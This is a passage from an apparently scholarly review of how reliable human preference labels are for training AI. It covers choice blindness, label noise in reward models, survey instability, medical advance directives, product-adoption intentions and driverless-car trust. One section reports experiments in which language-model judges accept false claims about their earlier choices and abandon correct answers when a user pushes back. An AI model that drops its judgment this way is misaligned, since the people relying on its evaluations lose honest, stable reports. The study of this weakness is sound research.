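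Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same trick on fifty people recruited online, who each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies from a public dataset that Anthropic had released for training AI systems. After some of the choices, participants saw a single reply labelled as the one they had selected and were asked to explain why it was better. Four times per person, the reply shown was the one they had rejected.

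Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people objected to none. One participant had preferred a reply that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. When the page instead showed the other reply, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The written explanations complicate the 91% figure. In 34.5% of the swaps, participants' reasons matched the reply they had originally chosen, even though a different one was on the screen. In 21%, the reasons matched the substitute, and in another 35.5% they were too vague to match either, such as "Good response. I like it". Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly said that the displayed reply was not the one they had selected, so criticizing the reply did not count. Nine participants who had not objected to any swap described the manipulation in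 a questionnaire afterwards.

At least a third of the swaps therefore left some trace of the original choice. A person who doesn't report a swap may still have had a real preference, but forgotten which text it applied to or assumed that the website made an error not worth reporting. Someone who accepts the substitute may also have had a slight preference a moment earlier.

The sample was also small. Wu's 95% confidence interval for the share undetected, 86% to 94%, is what 200 independent swaps would give, but all 18 detections came from 11 people, so the true uncertainty is larger. The replies were short and came from an existing dataset, and participants had little at stake. Many pairs also seem to have been close in quality, since participants agreed with the dataset's own labels only 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. People might notice more swaps if the question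 concerned their own medical care.

The experiment shows that labellers are a weak safeguard against software mistakes. The 91% does not estimate how many labels are wrong, because in ordinary annotation the computer stores the first click and nobody swaps the replies afterwards. Wu gives a real example of a software mistake, a scoring bug in the widely used dataset UltraFeedback. Correcting it changed which reply counted as preferred in nearly half of the examples, and the bug was found only months after release, when somebody inspected the data by hand.

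### Replacing the labellers with AI judges

Wu also tested fifteen language models that developers might use in place of human labellers. Each model compared 200 pairs of replies and gave reasons for its choices. Wu then calmly told the model that it had preferred the other reply and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted this false statement at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time.

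The nine had an advantage over people because their original answer was still in their input. When Wu asked for a choice without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Three other models also got significantly worse, one improved, and six still caught nearly every false statement. Some models apparently compare the statement with their earlier reasons, and others reread the replies.

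Most of the models gave in under pressure. Wu correctly stated which reply a model had chosen, then said that the other was much better and that the model should reconsider. Across the thirteen models given this test in its intended form, the median rate of giving in was 91%. This weakness differs from choice blindness because the models abandoned their original answer while it was still available to them. Developers can avoid this problem more easily than they can avoid asking about close pairs, because a fixed labelling procedure need not include a user who argues. The models were also more likely to accept a false statement about their choice when that choice had disagreed with the human label, which Wu took as a sign of a weak preference.

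### Training on swapped labels

To test the effect of bad labels, Wu randomly swapped a fraction of the labels in the same dataset's 160,800 training pairs. Wu then trained two reward models on the result, one with 86 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and one with 2 billion, and measured their *reward margin*, which is how much higher the preferred reply scored than the other on average, and their *pairwise accuracy*, the share of test pairs in which the preferred reply scored higher.

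The smaller model's margin halved when 16% of the labels were wrong, and the larger model's halved when 33% were wrong. Pairwise accuracy hardly changed. In the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20%, and 4.5 points with 30%.

The Bradley-Terry formula helps to explain the difference. If an option should win with probability P and someone flips a fraction s of the labels at random, it wins with probability

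P′ = s + (1 − 2s)P

An option that leads by three points should win 95% of the time. If 16% of labels are flipped, it wins 81% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of only 1.4 points. The lead has roughly halved, but accuracy measures only which option is ahead, and that hasn't changed. With enough data, random flips never reverse the order if they affect fewer than half of the labels.

A smaller margin would therefore be harmless in itself for a system that picks the highest score. But real datasets are limited, and when the signal is weaker, chance patterns in the data can affect the ranking more easily. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from the version trained on the original labels, and with 30% swapped it ranked 20% differently. Scores also depended more on the length of a reply.

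Wu then used the smaller models' scores to pick the best of up to 64 replies to each of 200 prompts. A reward model trained on the original labels scored the winners. The benefit of picking shrank as the labels got worse and vanished at 50%, where the labels contain no information. Yet the corrupted models' scores for the winners kept rising as the number of candidates grew. This would happen with any scoring rule, because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of four, so the rise is not a sign of improvement.

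Which labels were wrong also mattered. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping those on the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. Wu connects this to people's uncertainty about close pairs. But the experiment reversed every close pair, whereas undecided labellers would get only about half of them wrong. The experiment is a better model of a shared bias, such as a habit of choosing the longer reply whenever two seem equally good.

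### Where answers hold steady

Experimenters usually look for reversals where they expect to find them. Lichtenstein and Slovic gave the two bets in each pair almost the same average value, and Hsee's dictionaries each had one obvious fault or merit. The reversal rates from these studies would greatly overstate how often people reverse their choice on a query in which one option is better in every important respect. Ariely's students agreed that the rare wine was worth more, even when the prices they gave were strange.

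People's certainty is less helpful for telling which of their judgments are reliable. Lichtenstein and Slovic asked participants to rate how strongly they preferred each bet they chose, from "slight" to "very strong". The ratings were just as high when participants later reversed their preference as when they were consistent.

Familiarity helps stabilise preferences, mainly when it includes the trade-off in question. *Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) tested 84 students with unpleasant noises that differed in loudness, length and the number of points participants earned for listening. Some students read descriptions of ten noises, each presented twice, and others also heard them. A third group made 20 easy choices in which one noise was as loud and as long as the other but earned more points. The last group made 20 hard choices in which they had to accept more noise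 to earn more points. Preferences stabilised fastest among the students who made the hard choices.

*Preference Discovery*, a theoretical paper that builds on Plott's hypothesis, adds that people may never learn their tastes for things they rarely encounter or expect to dislike. Both conditions apply to much of what developers need to ask about. The 40-year-old woman can say with confidence that she would rather have a machine that doesn't pinch her, and she probably knows how much privacy she likes at home. But choosing between a machine and a stranger may require her to give up company for privacy when she has less of both, and she has had no practice at making that trade.

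## The same question asked again

A simpler test than rewording a question is to ask the same person exactly the same question days or years later. *Response instability* is how often the answer changes.

Asking the same question again reveals random error and *non-attitudes*, which are answers from people who have no opinion on the question. Someone with no opinion who picks at random will often pick a different answer next time. But repetition can't reveal an error that a person makes every time. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean "informative" and another "emotionally supportive". Each could rate replies with perfect consistency while answering a question the developer did not mean to ask. Similarly, a healthy person could overestimate the misery of dialysis every time they are asked.

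Asking twice also leaves the cause of a change unclear. Suppose 20% of people change their answer to a yes-or-no question. Perhaps 40% have no opinion and answer at random, so half of them change, while everyone else answers consistently. Or perhaps everyone has an opinion but misreports it 11% of the time, which makes the chance that exactly one of two answers is wrong 2 × 0.11 × 0.89, or about 20%. In the second case every label contains some information, but in the first, 40% of the labels contain none. Telling these cases apart takes many repetitions. After ten rounds, the answers of people who respond at random would split roughly five to five.

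### Voters without opinions, or questions without clear meanings

The classic study of non-attitudes, political scientist Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), used a survey that asked the same Americans the same policy questions three times, about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 65% of people took the same side twice in a row, and 50% would have done so by chance.

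If these people had gradually changed their minds, their older answers should predict their latest ones less well than recent answers do. With a correlation of 0.4 between answers two years apart, steady drift would give about 0.16 over four years. Converse found that answers from four years earlier predicted the latest ones just as well as answers from two years earlier. We would expect this if some people have a fixed opinion and the rest answer at random. This model fitted almost perfectly for a question about whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power. Converse estimated that fewer than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on it. The fit was a little worse for other questions, on which Converse thought a small group had changed their minds.

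Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, estimated how vague the questions were and attributed nearly all the inconsistency to that vagueness instead. Converse's main evidence also fits this account. If everyone has a fixed opinion and a vague question adds new random error each time, old answers will predict a person's next answer as well as recent ones do.

Converse had anticipated the objection that the questions were badly written. He found that people who had brought up a topic unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much more stable answers about it, almost as stable as party loyalty. The same wording therefore measured some people's opinions much better than others'. This is good evidence that stability depends partly on the respondent, although people who care about a topic may also be better at guessing what a vague question means.

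Zaller and Feldman (1992) doubt that most people have a ready-made opinion for a survey to measure. They argue that people have many half-formed and conflicting thoughts about an issue and answer based on whichever come to mind. This view is close to the theory of constructed preferences.

The latest work on the dispute is Jenke and King's *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability?* (2026). According to PPC Land's *Harvard finds better surveys still cannot cut 23% flip rate*, they ran nine tests of whether poor questions make answers unstable, mainly using a 2008 election questionnaire. About 23% of answers still changed with better questions, and they could not distinguish this rate from an estimate made 75 years earlier. If preference queries behave like political questions, clearer wording alone will not make the answers stable.

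### One kidney and two patients

Most preference queries ask for a choice between two concrete options, which may be easier to answer than a question about the role of government. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of choice. Participants chose which of two invented patients should receive the only available kidney. They judged 60 pairs per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared repeatedly, with the patients and their details in a different order.

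In the larger of two studies, 52 people answered at least half of the questions. They made their own usual choice more than 99% of the time on three easy pairs, and 86 to 88% of the time on three controversial pairs. Two randomly chosen answers from the same person to the same controversial pair would differ about 20% of the time, which is close to the rate in political surveys.

In one controversial pair, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependent. The second would gain 20 years, had waited three and had no dependents. Participants' choices split 53% to 47%, but few individuals can have been choosing at random. Someone who saw the pair 20 times and chose at random would make their more frequent choice about 59% of the time, while participants averaged 86%. Still, only five of the 52 participants chose the same patient every time in each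 of the six pairs.

Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. People took longer over their unusual choices (a median of eight seconds, compared with six), and when a pop-up asked them to confirm a choice, they changed it less than 2% of the time. The changes had more to do with how close the decision was. Boerstler and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model to estimate how much priority each participant gave to each patient. People changed their answers more often when the estimates for the two patients were close, as the model predicts.

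Boerstler and colleagues point out that this is a problem for learning systems, because close cases are the most informative about where a person's preference switches from one option to the other. A method that searches for informative questions will therefore tend to choose the ones with the least stable answers. Some participants may also have been indifferent between the two patients, in which case changing their answer would not be a contradiction.

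The team also trained a separate model on each session's answers and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Models from two sessions of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, while models of two different people agreed on 73%. The gap between these figures is not a fair measure of how much more people agree with themselves than with others, because the models of different people were trained on all of each person's sessions, while the others were trained on only one session each. Even when the answers came from a fixed rule, models from different sessions agreed on only 89% of pairs, so limited data explains about half of the disagreement between a person's own sessions.

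### Changed answers and changed rules

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger version of the experiment. It analyses 404 people who completed three to five sessions, out of 1,227 who passed the attention checks. The people who dropped out may have been less careful, so the results may understate how often people change their answers.

Eight features described each patient, and six pairs appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual choice 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Their choices were most stable when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and changed more often when the features split two against two or four against four.

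Keswani and colleagues also looked for changes in how people decided. They fitted a model to each session's answers and measured how often the models from two sessions agreed on 10,000 random pairs, corrected for chance. If two models agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, the corrected score is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

An answer can change when the rule behind it does not. A woman who always gives the same weight to waiting time and years of life gained may still go back and forth on two patients whose totals are nearly equal. A rule can also change when the answers do not. A man may consider all eight features in the first session and only years of life gained in the last, yet choose the same patient in all six repeated pairs. Keswani and colleagues split participants at the median on both measures:

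| | Steadier decision rule | Less steady decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| Steadier answers | 147 people | 49 people |
| Less steady answers | 55 people | 153 people |

People with steadier answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. Those with less steady answers but a steadier rule kept using many features. The 153 people who were less steady on both measures also used many features, but kept changing how much weight they gave to each.

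The boundaries between these groups are somewhat arbitrary, since a median split can put two nearly identical people into different groups. Random answers would also make a fitted rule appear to change, because the model is fitted to only 60 answers per session. Some of the 153 may therefore have applied a fixed rule carelessly.

People who changed their answers more often when a question was repeated were harder to predict. When Keswani and colleagues trained a separate neural network on each person's answers, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent group than for the most consistent. They also trained a version of GPT-2, an early language model, on everyone's answers together. The gap was 5 points for that model, but it predicted every group less accurately than the individual networks did.

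Some of this error is unavoidable. If someone breaks their own rule at random one time in six, even a perfect model of the rule will mispredict one answer in six. But random departures should not become more common over time. For the least steady group, the error rate rose with the number of questions since training in three of four tests, and the fourth narrowly missed significance. Some people in this group therefore probably changed how they decided.

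Whether an AI system should follow such a change depends on its cause. People who use fewer features over time may have worked out what matters to them, which would make their later answers better labels, or they may have grown tired and started to take shortcuts, which would make their earlier answers better. Giving more weight to recent choices would help in the first case and do harm in the second. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell the two apart from choices alone, even over many sessions, and also need to ask people for their reasons.

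### Contradictions in AI feedback data

In most feedback datasets, the same person rarely rates the same thing twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeats and near-repeats in two that contained some. In PRISM, people rated chatbots' replies, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were.

To find similar prompts, the team used a language model that turns prompts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. They kept pairs that the same person had rated and whose similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where 1 means identical. They called a pair inconsistent if the person's two scores differed by at least 15 points on a scale of about 100 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

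In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM pairs, the prompt, the reply and the chatbot were all identical. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave scores of 89 and 15 to the same accurate answer about whether you can bury a geocache, a container that people hide for others to find. In PluriHarms, one person rated the harm of a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls at 100, and a reworded version at 0.

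The overall percentages also include reasonable differences in scores. The PRISM figure covers pairs with similar prompts, but the replies didn't have to be identical. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had the same reply, and giving different replies different scores isn't contradictory. When the team checked a much larger pool of PRISM pairs at the same threshold, the rate rose to 54.9%. PRISM showed people several chatbots' replies to an opening prompt, so many of these pairs probably compare rival replies that people were supposed to tell apart. We also can't turn the 44 cases of identical exchanges into a rate, because the team studied only those that people had rated inconsistently and we don't know how many others they rated consistently.

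The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts. In four of them, the prompts differed in ways that should affect the rating. In one pair, for example, one prompt asked how a school records grades and the other asked what personal details it keeps about pupils. For the three pairs that the team considered equivalent, 29% of people's scores were more than 15 points apart and 17% were more than 30 points apart. These are better estimates of inconsistency, although a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent. In a follow-up survey of only 15 people, two (about 13%) rated equivalent prompts inconsistently.

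The average ratings help separate random from systematic error. The first reactor prompt averaged 80 and the second 65, so the wording shifted scores in one direction. The first mentioned ignoring alarms, which may have sounded more like sabotage. Two prompts about finding weaknesses in software averaged 48 and 49, even though 22% of people scored the two more than 30 points apart. Averaging would remove most of the error for the software prompts, but not for the reactor prompts.

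Ghafouri and colleagues classified the 44 identical exchanges by hand. They counted 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement errors and one as a real but unsettled preference. One of the measurement errors was a high score for a chatbot that had only repeated the user's message. To decide, they asked whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about such an exchange. They classified all 18 cases of greetings, thanks and similar content as non-attitudes, but this result follows largely from the method. Someone who gave a greeting a 10 may instead have thought it worse than the replies shown beside it, or moved the slider by mistake. They acknowledge that others might classify borderline cases differently.

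### Do inconsistent annotators change the verdict?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the more inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. To measure inconsistency, they sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm, then compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied in random sets of that person's ratings. Neither this result nor the 13-point gap in average harm ratings comes from repeated questions.

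This measure can penalise careful judgment. Suppose one annotator rates four privacy requests 95, 95, 100 and 100, while another rates them 20, 45, 70 and 95 because some are much worse than others. The second annotator will usually look less consistent. Comparing each person's ratings with random sets of their own ratings corrects for some differences in how people use the scale. But someone who gives nearly 100 to everything in a harmful theme and nearly 0 to everything harmless still looks very consistent. The strong correlation between inconsistency and lower harm ratings (−0.65) may therefore partly reflect how people use the scale.

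The 18.6% also looks too high. To get a verdict, the team repeatedly drew five annotators and checked whether most of them rated the prompt above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the annotators, instead of from everyone, flipped the verdict for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it for 11. PluriHarms contains 150 prompts, so 17 flips would be about 11%, and 18.6% matches the sum of the two counts. Discarding a random half of the annotators would also flip some close verdicts, but the team does not report how many.

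In the same analysis, most annotators' ratings varied less within a theme than in random sets, so their answers did depend on the content. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that age, education, politics and other personal traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so developers can't solve the problem by recruiting different people.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that existing statistical models, which give each annotator or question its own error rate, are not enough because different errors need different treatment. They say a developer should discard an answer with no opinion behind it, but ask a better question if the answer depends on the wording. This seems right in principle, but it requires a reliable way to tell the two kinds of answer apart, and classifying cases by hand is not reliable.

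Another objection is that errors average out in large datasets. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that inconsistent annotators lean towards lower harm ratings. That finding depends on the doubtful measure, and the 15-point difference between the reactor prompts supports their answer better. They also argue that carelessness alone doesn't explain the contradictions, which persisted among people who had passed attention checks and varied with wording and content. But someone can pass an attention check without reading every reply carefully, and a high score for a chatbot that only repeated the user's words looks like carelessness.

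Cost is a weaker objection to repeating questions. Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 annotation job would add $250. They say nobody yet knows how common these contradictions are in other datasets, or whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

### Wishes about future medical care

Hospitals have long relied on answers people give about situations they have not yet faced. An advance directive records which treatments a person would want if she became too ill to say so. A directive, like a preference label, is useful only if it still reflects the person's wishes when somebody acts on it.

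Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reviewed 25 studies that recorded the wishes of 5,711 patients at least twice, on matters such as resuscitation, where to die, and whether to put comfort before a longer life. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their wishes at least once. Earlier reviews had found such wishes stable, but they drew on studies that recorded them only twice, a short time apart.

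Among the 15 best studies, the share of patients who changed their wishes was about seven percentage points higher for each additional time they were asked. Random error alone would produce a rise. If a patient departs from her usual answer 10% of the time, she has an 18% chance of giving inconsistent answers when asked twice and a 52% chance when asked seven times. A study can therefore find that half of its patients changed their wishes even if their underlying preferences stayed the same.

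Changes that follow events are better evidence that wishes really shift. The review describes one study in which patients who had recently been in hospital tended to switch to wanting to die at home. In other studies, patients who felt hopeless shifted towards preferring quality of life over length of life, and patients who misunderstood their prognosis shifted towards wanting more aggressive treatment. A study that measured terminally ill patients' will to live every 12 hours found that it rose and fell with their health and mood. Results for patients with poor well-being were mixed. They changed their minds less often in one study, but in another they were more likely to switch to wanting to die in an institution.

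Broad aims might be more stable than wishes about particular treatments, although Murali and colleagues found no overall difference in how often patients changed each. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, frail older people were asked up to three times over 24 weeks how important various aims were to them. The importance of extending life was stable for only 61% of them, while five other aims, including comfort and independence, were stable for at least 80%. This is partly because nearly everyone wanted comfort each time, while opinions on extending life were divided.

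*End-of-Life Care Preferences of Older Patients with Multimorbidity*, a review of research on older people with several illnesses, found that most would accept resuscitation, a ventilator or continued dialysis in their present state of health. Fewer would accept such treatment when they imagined being terminally ill or dependent on others. People often adapt to illness better than they expect, so some who refuse treatment for an imagined state might want it once they are in it. The review cannot show how many would change their minds, because it compares answers about different states and does not follow the same people as their health declines.

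When an AI system learns from someone over many years, a long record of consistent answers is less reassuring because the person's health can change. Suppose the 40-year-old woman says every year until she is 70 that she would rather have a machine help her dress. Then, in the first weeks after a stroke, she asks for a person. A reward model that gave every label equal weight would treat her latest answer as one error among thirty-one, although it is the only one she gave while she needed the help. But she may feel differently once she has adapted, so the system would need to ask her again some months later.

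## What people said about new technologies and what they then did

People can say for years that they would like a new technology and still not want it once it is on sale. In the late 1980s, GO Corporation developed an early tablet computer that people wrote on with a pen. *Learning, Thinking, Buying, Using* (Alexander, 2008) recounts that investors put in $75 million and the market seemed enthusiastic, but after six years the product was not selling, and the company soon went out of business.

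Companies also fail with ordinary products, so GO's story does not show that novelty caused its failure. To test whether unfamiliarity makes people's answers less reliable, researchers need to ask the same people about products that vary in novelty, then compare their answers with what they do.

### What makes a product really new

Marketing researchers distinguish *really new products* from improved versions of familiar ones. Feurer, Hoeffler and colleagues (2021), in *Consumers’ Response to Really New Products*, note that the field has no agreed definition. Alexander uses four criteria that Steve Hoeffler proposed in 2003. Compared with an improved version of something familiar, people think that a really new product

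1. lets them do more that they can't easily do now,
2. requires them to change their behaviour more to get the benefits,
3. has less certain benefits, and
4. leaves them less sure how to weigh its benefits against its costs, partly because they have never had to make that trade-off.

New technology alone does not make a product hard to judge. Feurer and colleagues compare a driverless car with a refrigerator that chills food using sound waves. The refrigerator's owner uses it like any other refrigerator and can easily judge what it is worth to her. The buyer of a driverless car has to guess what she would do with the time and whether she would miss driving. A machine that helps the 40-year-old woman dress would probably meet all four criteria.

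### Twenty-eight products and 1,738 intentions

In the late summer of 2004, Alexander surveyed 2,692 members of the online panel of CBS, an American broadcaster, about 28 entertainment and communication products. Participants said which products they did not own but intended to get within six months, then rated each of these on four statements, one for each of Hoeffler's criteria. Total scores could range from 4 (not new at all) to 20 (extremely new). Flat-screen televisions had the lowest average, 8.87, and blogging services the highest, 11.77.

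A product's age did not determine its score. Flat-screen and streaming television came out in the same year, but streaming scored 11.32 because people were less sure of its benefits and expected to have to change their habits. But even blogging scored below the scale's midpoint of 12. The machine that helps people dress would presumably score much higher, so applying Alexander's results to it means extrapolating well beyond the data.

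The four criteria also did not all increase together. People were less certain about the benefits of products that would require them to change their behaviour, but more certain about the benefits of products that would let them do new things. A high score therefore mostly reflected uncertainty and disruption.

People were more than four times as likely to say they would get the least new products as the newest ones. Four months later, Alexander contacted the 1,622 people who had said they would get at least one of the ten least new or twelve newest products. The 620 who replied had stated 1,738 intentions between them. An estimated 28 to 37% of those who had said they would get a flat-screen television had done so, compared with 13 to 19% for blogging services (95% confidence intervals). About two thirds of those who had said they would get the least new product had not yet got it, although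 they still had two months left to do so.

These intervals make the evidence about newness look stronger than it is. Alexander had 1,738 intentions but only 22 products, which differed in many ways besides newness. If people failed to take up blogging for a reason specific to blogging, asking another thousand people about it would not show that the cause was something other than newness. Alexander therefore ran a stricter analysis, first estimating a follow-through rate for each product and then testing whether newer products had lower rates. Newness alone no longer had a statistically significant effect (p = 0.216), but the effect was significant (p = 0.019) after Alexander adjusted for price and for how many panel members already owned the product.

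The adjustment is reasonable because some of the least new products, such as flat-screen televisions, were expensive in 2004, and their prices could have hidden part of the effect. But the result depends on adjusting for two other features across 22 products, so it is only moderate evidence that newness lowers follow-through.

The timing of purchases is more convincing. One month after the survey, a product's newness made no clear difference to how often people followed through. Over the next two months, follow-through rose for the least new products and fell for the newest. This difference remained significant in the stricter analysis (p = 0.007), although that analysis counted each product three times, once for each month.

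Careless answers could explain part of the overall gap. Suppose 2 in every 100 people tick "yes" by mistake, whatever the product. If 20 in 100 say yes to a television and 5 in 100 say yes to a blogging service, mistakes make up 10% of the first group and 40% of the second. A smaller share of the blogging group would then follow through, even if everyone who meant "yes" was equally likely to do so. But careless answers should have produced a gap from the start, and there was no clear gap in the first month.

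### What a missed purchase can mean

Someone who does not buy a product may still have wanted it. In another study, Alexander asked business students at Duke University about 22 products, and 79 of the students came back for a second session about two weeks later. Students who intended to get a product had thought less about exactly when and where they would get it if the product was newer. Students also came across less new information about newer products between the two sessions. Some of the panel members who never started a blog may therefore have wanted one but never made a plan.

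This difference matters more for an AI assistant than for a company forecasting sales, which only needs to know how many people will buy. An assistant that shops for its owner can place the order itself, so the fact that she never got round to buying something is a poor reason to ignore her stated wish. But if she looked at the product in the shop and decided against it, the assistant should trust that later decision more. Alexander's data do not separate these cases.

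Alexander also contacted only people who had said they would get a product, so the study cannot show how often people rejected an unfamiliar product and later bought it. A developer would need to know this as well as how often people who said "yes" followed through. If people's doubts about new products are as unreliable as their enthusiasm, discounting every "yes" would make a reward model too conservative.

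### Buyers who mispredicted their own use

Alexander also describes a related project with John Lynch and Qing Wang, in which they asked people who were within a week of getting one of the new products how much they expected to use it. People who expected to use more features than average overestimated their use, and people who expected to use fewer underestimated it. Both errors were larger for newer products. Predictions of time spent using the product showed a similar pattern.

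Predictions that are only weakly related to actual use produce this pattern. If people use ten features on average, and their guesses contain no information about who will use more, those who guess 15 will overestimate by five on average and those who guess five will underestimate by five. The results therefore suggest that people's predictions were worse at distinguishing heavy users from light users when the product was newer.

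A single correction for everyone would fail here too, because the product alone does not indicate whether a particular person's prediction should be adjusted up or down. A learner could pull extreme predictions towards the average, more strongly for newer products, but it would then rely less on what the person said.

The finding also helps to separate unfamiliarity from hypothetical bias. These people were about to own the product, and most had presumably paid for it, so they had good reason to think about how they would use it. They were also predicting only about a week ahead. Even so, their predictions were not equally good for new and familiar products.

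### Does distance make people neglect practical details?

To explain why people follow through less on newer products, Alexander used *construal level theory*, which the psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope developed in the late 1990s. According to the theory, people think more abstractly about things that are far away in time or space, involve people unlike themselves, or are unlikely to happen. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, give the example of a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks about celebrating the couple's love, but the day before, she thinks about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel.

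According to the theory, abstract thinking also favours desirability over practicality. People care more about what a product would do for them when the purchase is far off, and more about the trouble of using it when the purchase is near. Alexander illustrates this with two imaginary products. When the purchase is far off, benefits count double, so a product's value is 2 × benefit − drawback. In the shop, drawbacks count double, so its value is benefit − 2 × drawback.

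| Product | Benefit | Cost | Value from a distance | Value in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved version of a familiar product | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Really new product | 2 | 3 | 1 | −4 |

People find a really new product and a less novel one equally appealing in advance. Both appeal less in the shop, but the really new one loses more of its appeal because its costs are larger. If people answer preference queries in this way, they will favour ambitious designs over practical ones, because the queries describe hypothetical future situations.

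Construal level theory fits only some of Alexander's results. Follow-through rose over time for the least new products, although the theory implies that it should fall for every product, and Alexander acknowledges that the theory cannot explain this. Really new products also attracted far fewer intentions from a distance, when the theory seems to imply that they should attract more because their large benefits count most then. Alexander plausibly explains this by people's uncertainty about the benefits. But if uncertainty can discourage people from planning a purchase, it can probably also discourage them from going through with one, and then the theory is not needed.

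Recent replications have given researchers more reason to doubt the theory. Calderon and colleagues organised 78 laboratories, which tested 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. In one experiment, participants imagined doing 19 everyday things either tomorrow or next year and chose between a concrete and an abstract description of each. For locking a door, the options were "putting a key in the lock" and "securing the house". People who imagined next year chose 9.41 abstract descriptions on average, compared with 9.09 for those who imagined tomorrow, a difference of 0.08 standard deviations. The original 1998 study, which had 32 participants, found a difference of 0.92 standard deviations.

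Another of their experiments is closer to a preference query because it varied how likely an event was. Participants imagined helping a friend who had either a 95% or a 5% chance of getting a new job and would move house only after getting it. The difference between the two conditions was 0.03 standard deviations, not statistically distinguishable from zero. Distance in space also had no clear effect. When participants imagined a person unlike themselves, they chose fewer abstract descriptions, the opposite of what the theory predicts. That effect disappeared after Calderon and colleagues adjusted for the abstract descriptions sounding more positive.

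Defenders of the theory disagree. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary on the project, attributes the project's results to inattentive participants, poor translations, and confusing or weak ways of creating distance. Its reanalysis and new experiment both found an effect of distance in time. *A case study for optimizing research paradigms*, which tested the same people at both distances, also found one. A small effect of time may well be real. But inattention probably does not explain why Calderon and colleagues found such a small effect, because their estimate was still 0.08 after they excluded people who could not say which time they had been told to imagine.

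Calderon and colleagues tested only whether distance makes people think more abstractly, not whether it makes desirability outweigh practicality. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory*, a 2025 talk at the SIPS psychology conference in Budapest, described a broader check of the literature by other researchers. They repeated 20 randomly selected studies with 6,513 participants in total, and 19 failed to replicate.

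Alexander's measurements do not depend on the theory, so the drop in follow-through could be real even if the explanation is wrong. But the replications weaken the case for expecting labellers to neglect practical details just because a question is about the distant future. They also suggest that asking people to imagine having a machine next week, rather than in ten years, would barely change how abstractly they think about it.

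### Before and after a driverless ride

Driverless cars are a good test of how reliable people's answers about AI are, because people had opinions about the cars long before they could ride in one. The most useful studies compare the same people's answers before and after a ride.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *An Exploration of Users' Trust in and Willingness to Pay*, recruited 30 people in Guangzhou, China, who had never been in a driverless vehicle. Each rode through the city for 40 minutes in a commercial taxi with nobody in the driver's seat. Average trust rose by 0.74 points on a seven-point scale. The team also measured "willingness to pay", using ratings of how willing participants were to use the service, including at a higher price, rather than an amount of money. These ratings rose by 0.69 points among the 20 men but did not clearly rise among the ten women, a group too small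 to show much.

Part of the increase in trust may come from a change in the questions. Before the ride, participants rated statements such as "I would feel safe in the autonomous vehicle". Afterwards they rated "I felt safe", and three of the other five statements changed in a similar way. A participant could feel safer than she expected on one trip without changing her view of driverless cars in general. Levine and colleagues found a similar problem in studies of predicted happiness. Every trip also went smoothly, with two experimenters on board.

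Feys, Rombaut and Vanhaverbeke (2021) found that attitudes also improved among 27 people who tried a partly automated car on a public road. Both groups were small, and the second car still needed a human driver to supervise it, so neither study shows that people are generally too pessimistic about such vehicles.

A larger study found that an unsatisfactory ride can also make attitudes worse. Long, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Before and after riding*, interviewed 161 people before and after they rode a driverless shuttle on open roads in Dunedin, Florida. When the shuttle braked abruptly, passengers became more worried about driving near one than about riding in one or meeting one on foot. A reward model trained only on passengers' ratings of their rides would miss these concerns.

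The direction of the change therefore seems to depend on how well the vehicle works. Someone who says she would not use a driverless taxi may be expressing a preference, such as wanting a driver to talk to, or a belief, such as expecting the car to brake badly. A smooth ride can correct the belief without changing what she values. A system that recorded her first answer as a preference might keep avoiding driverless taxis on her behalf after they had improved. Developers could reduce this problem by stating in the question how well the taxi works, although people may not believe them.

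### Riders compared with everyone else

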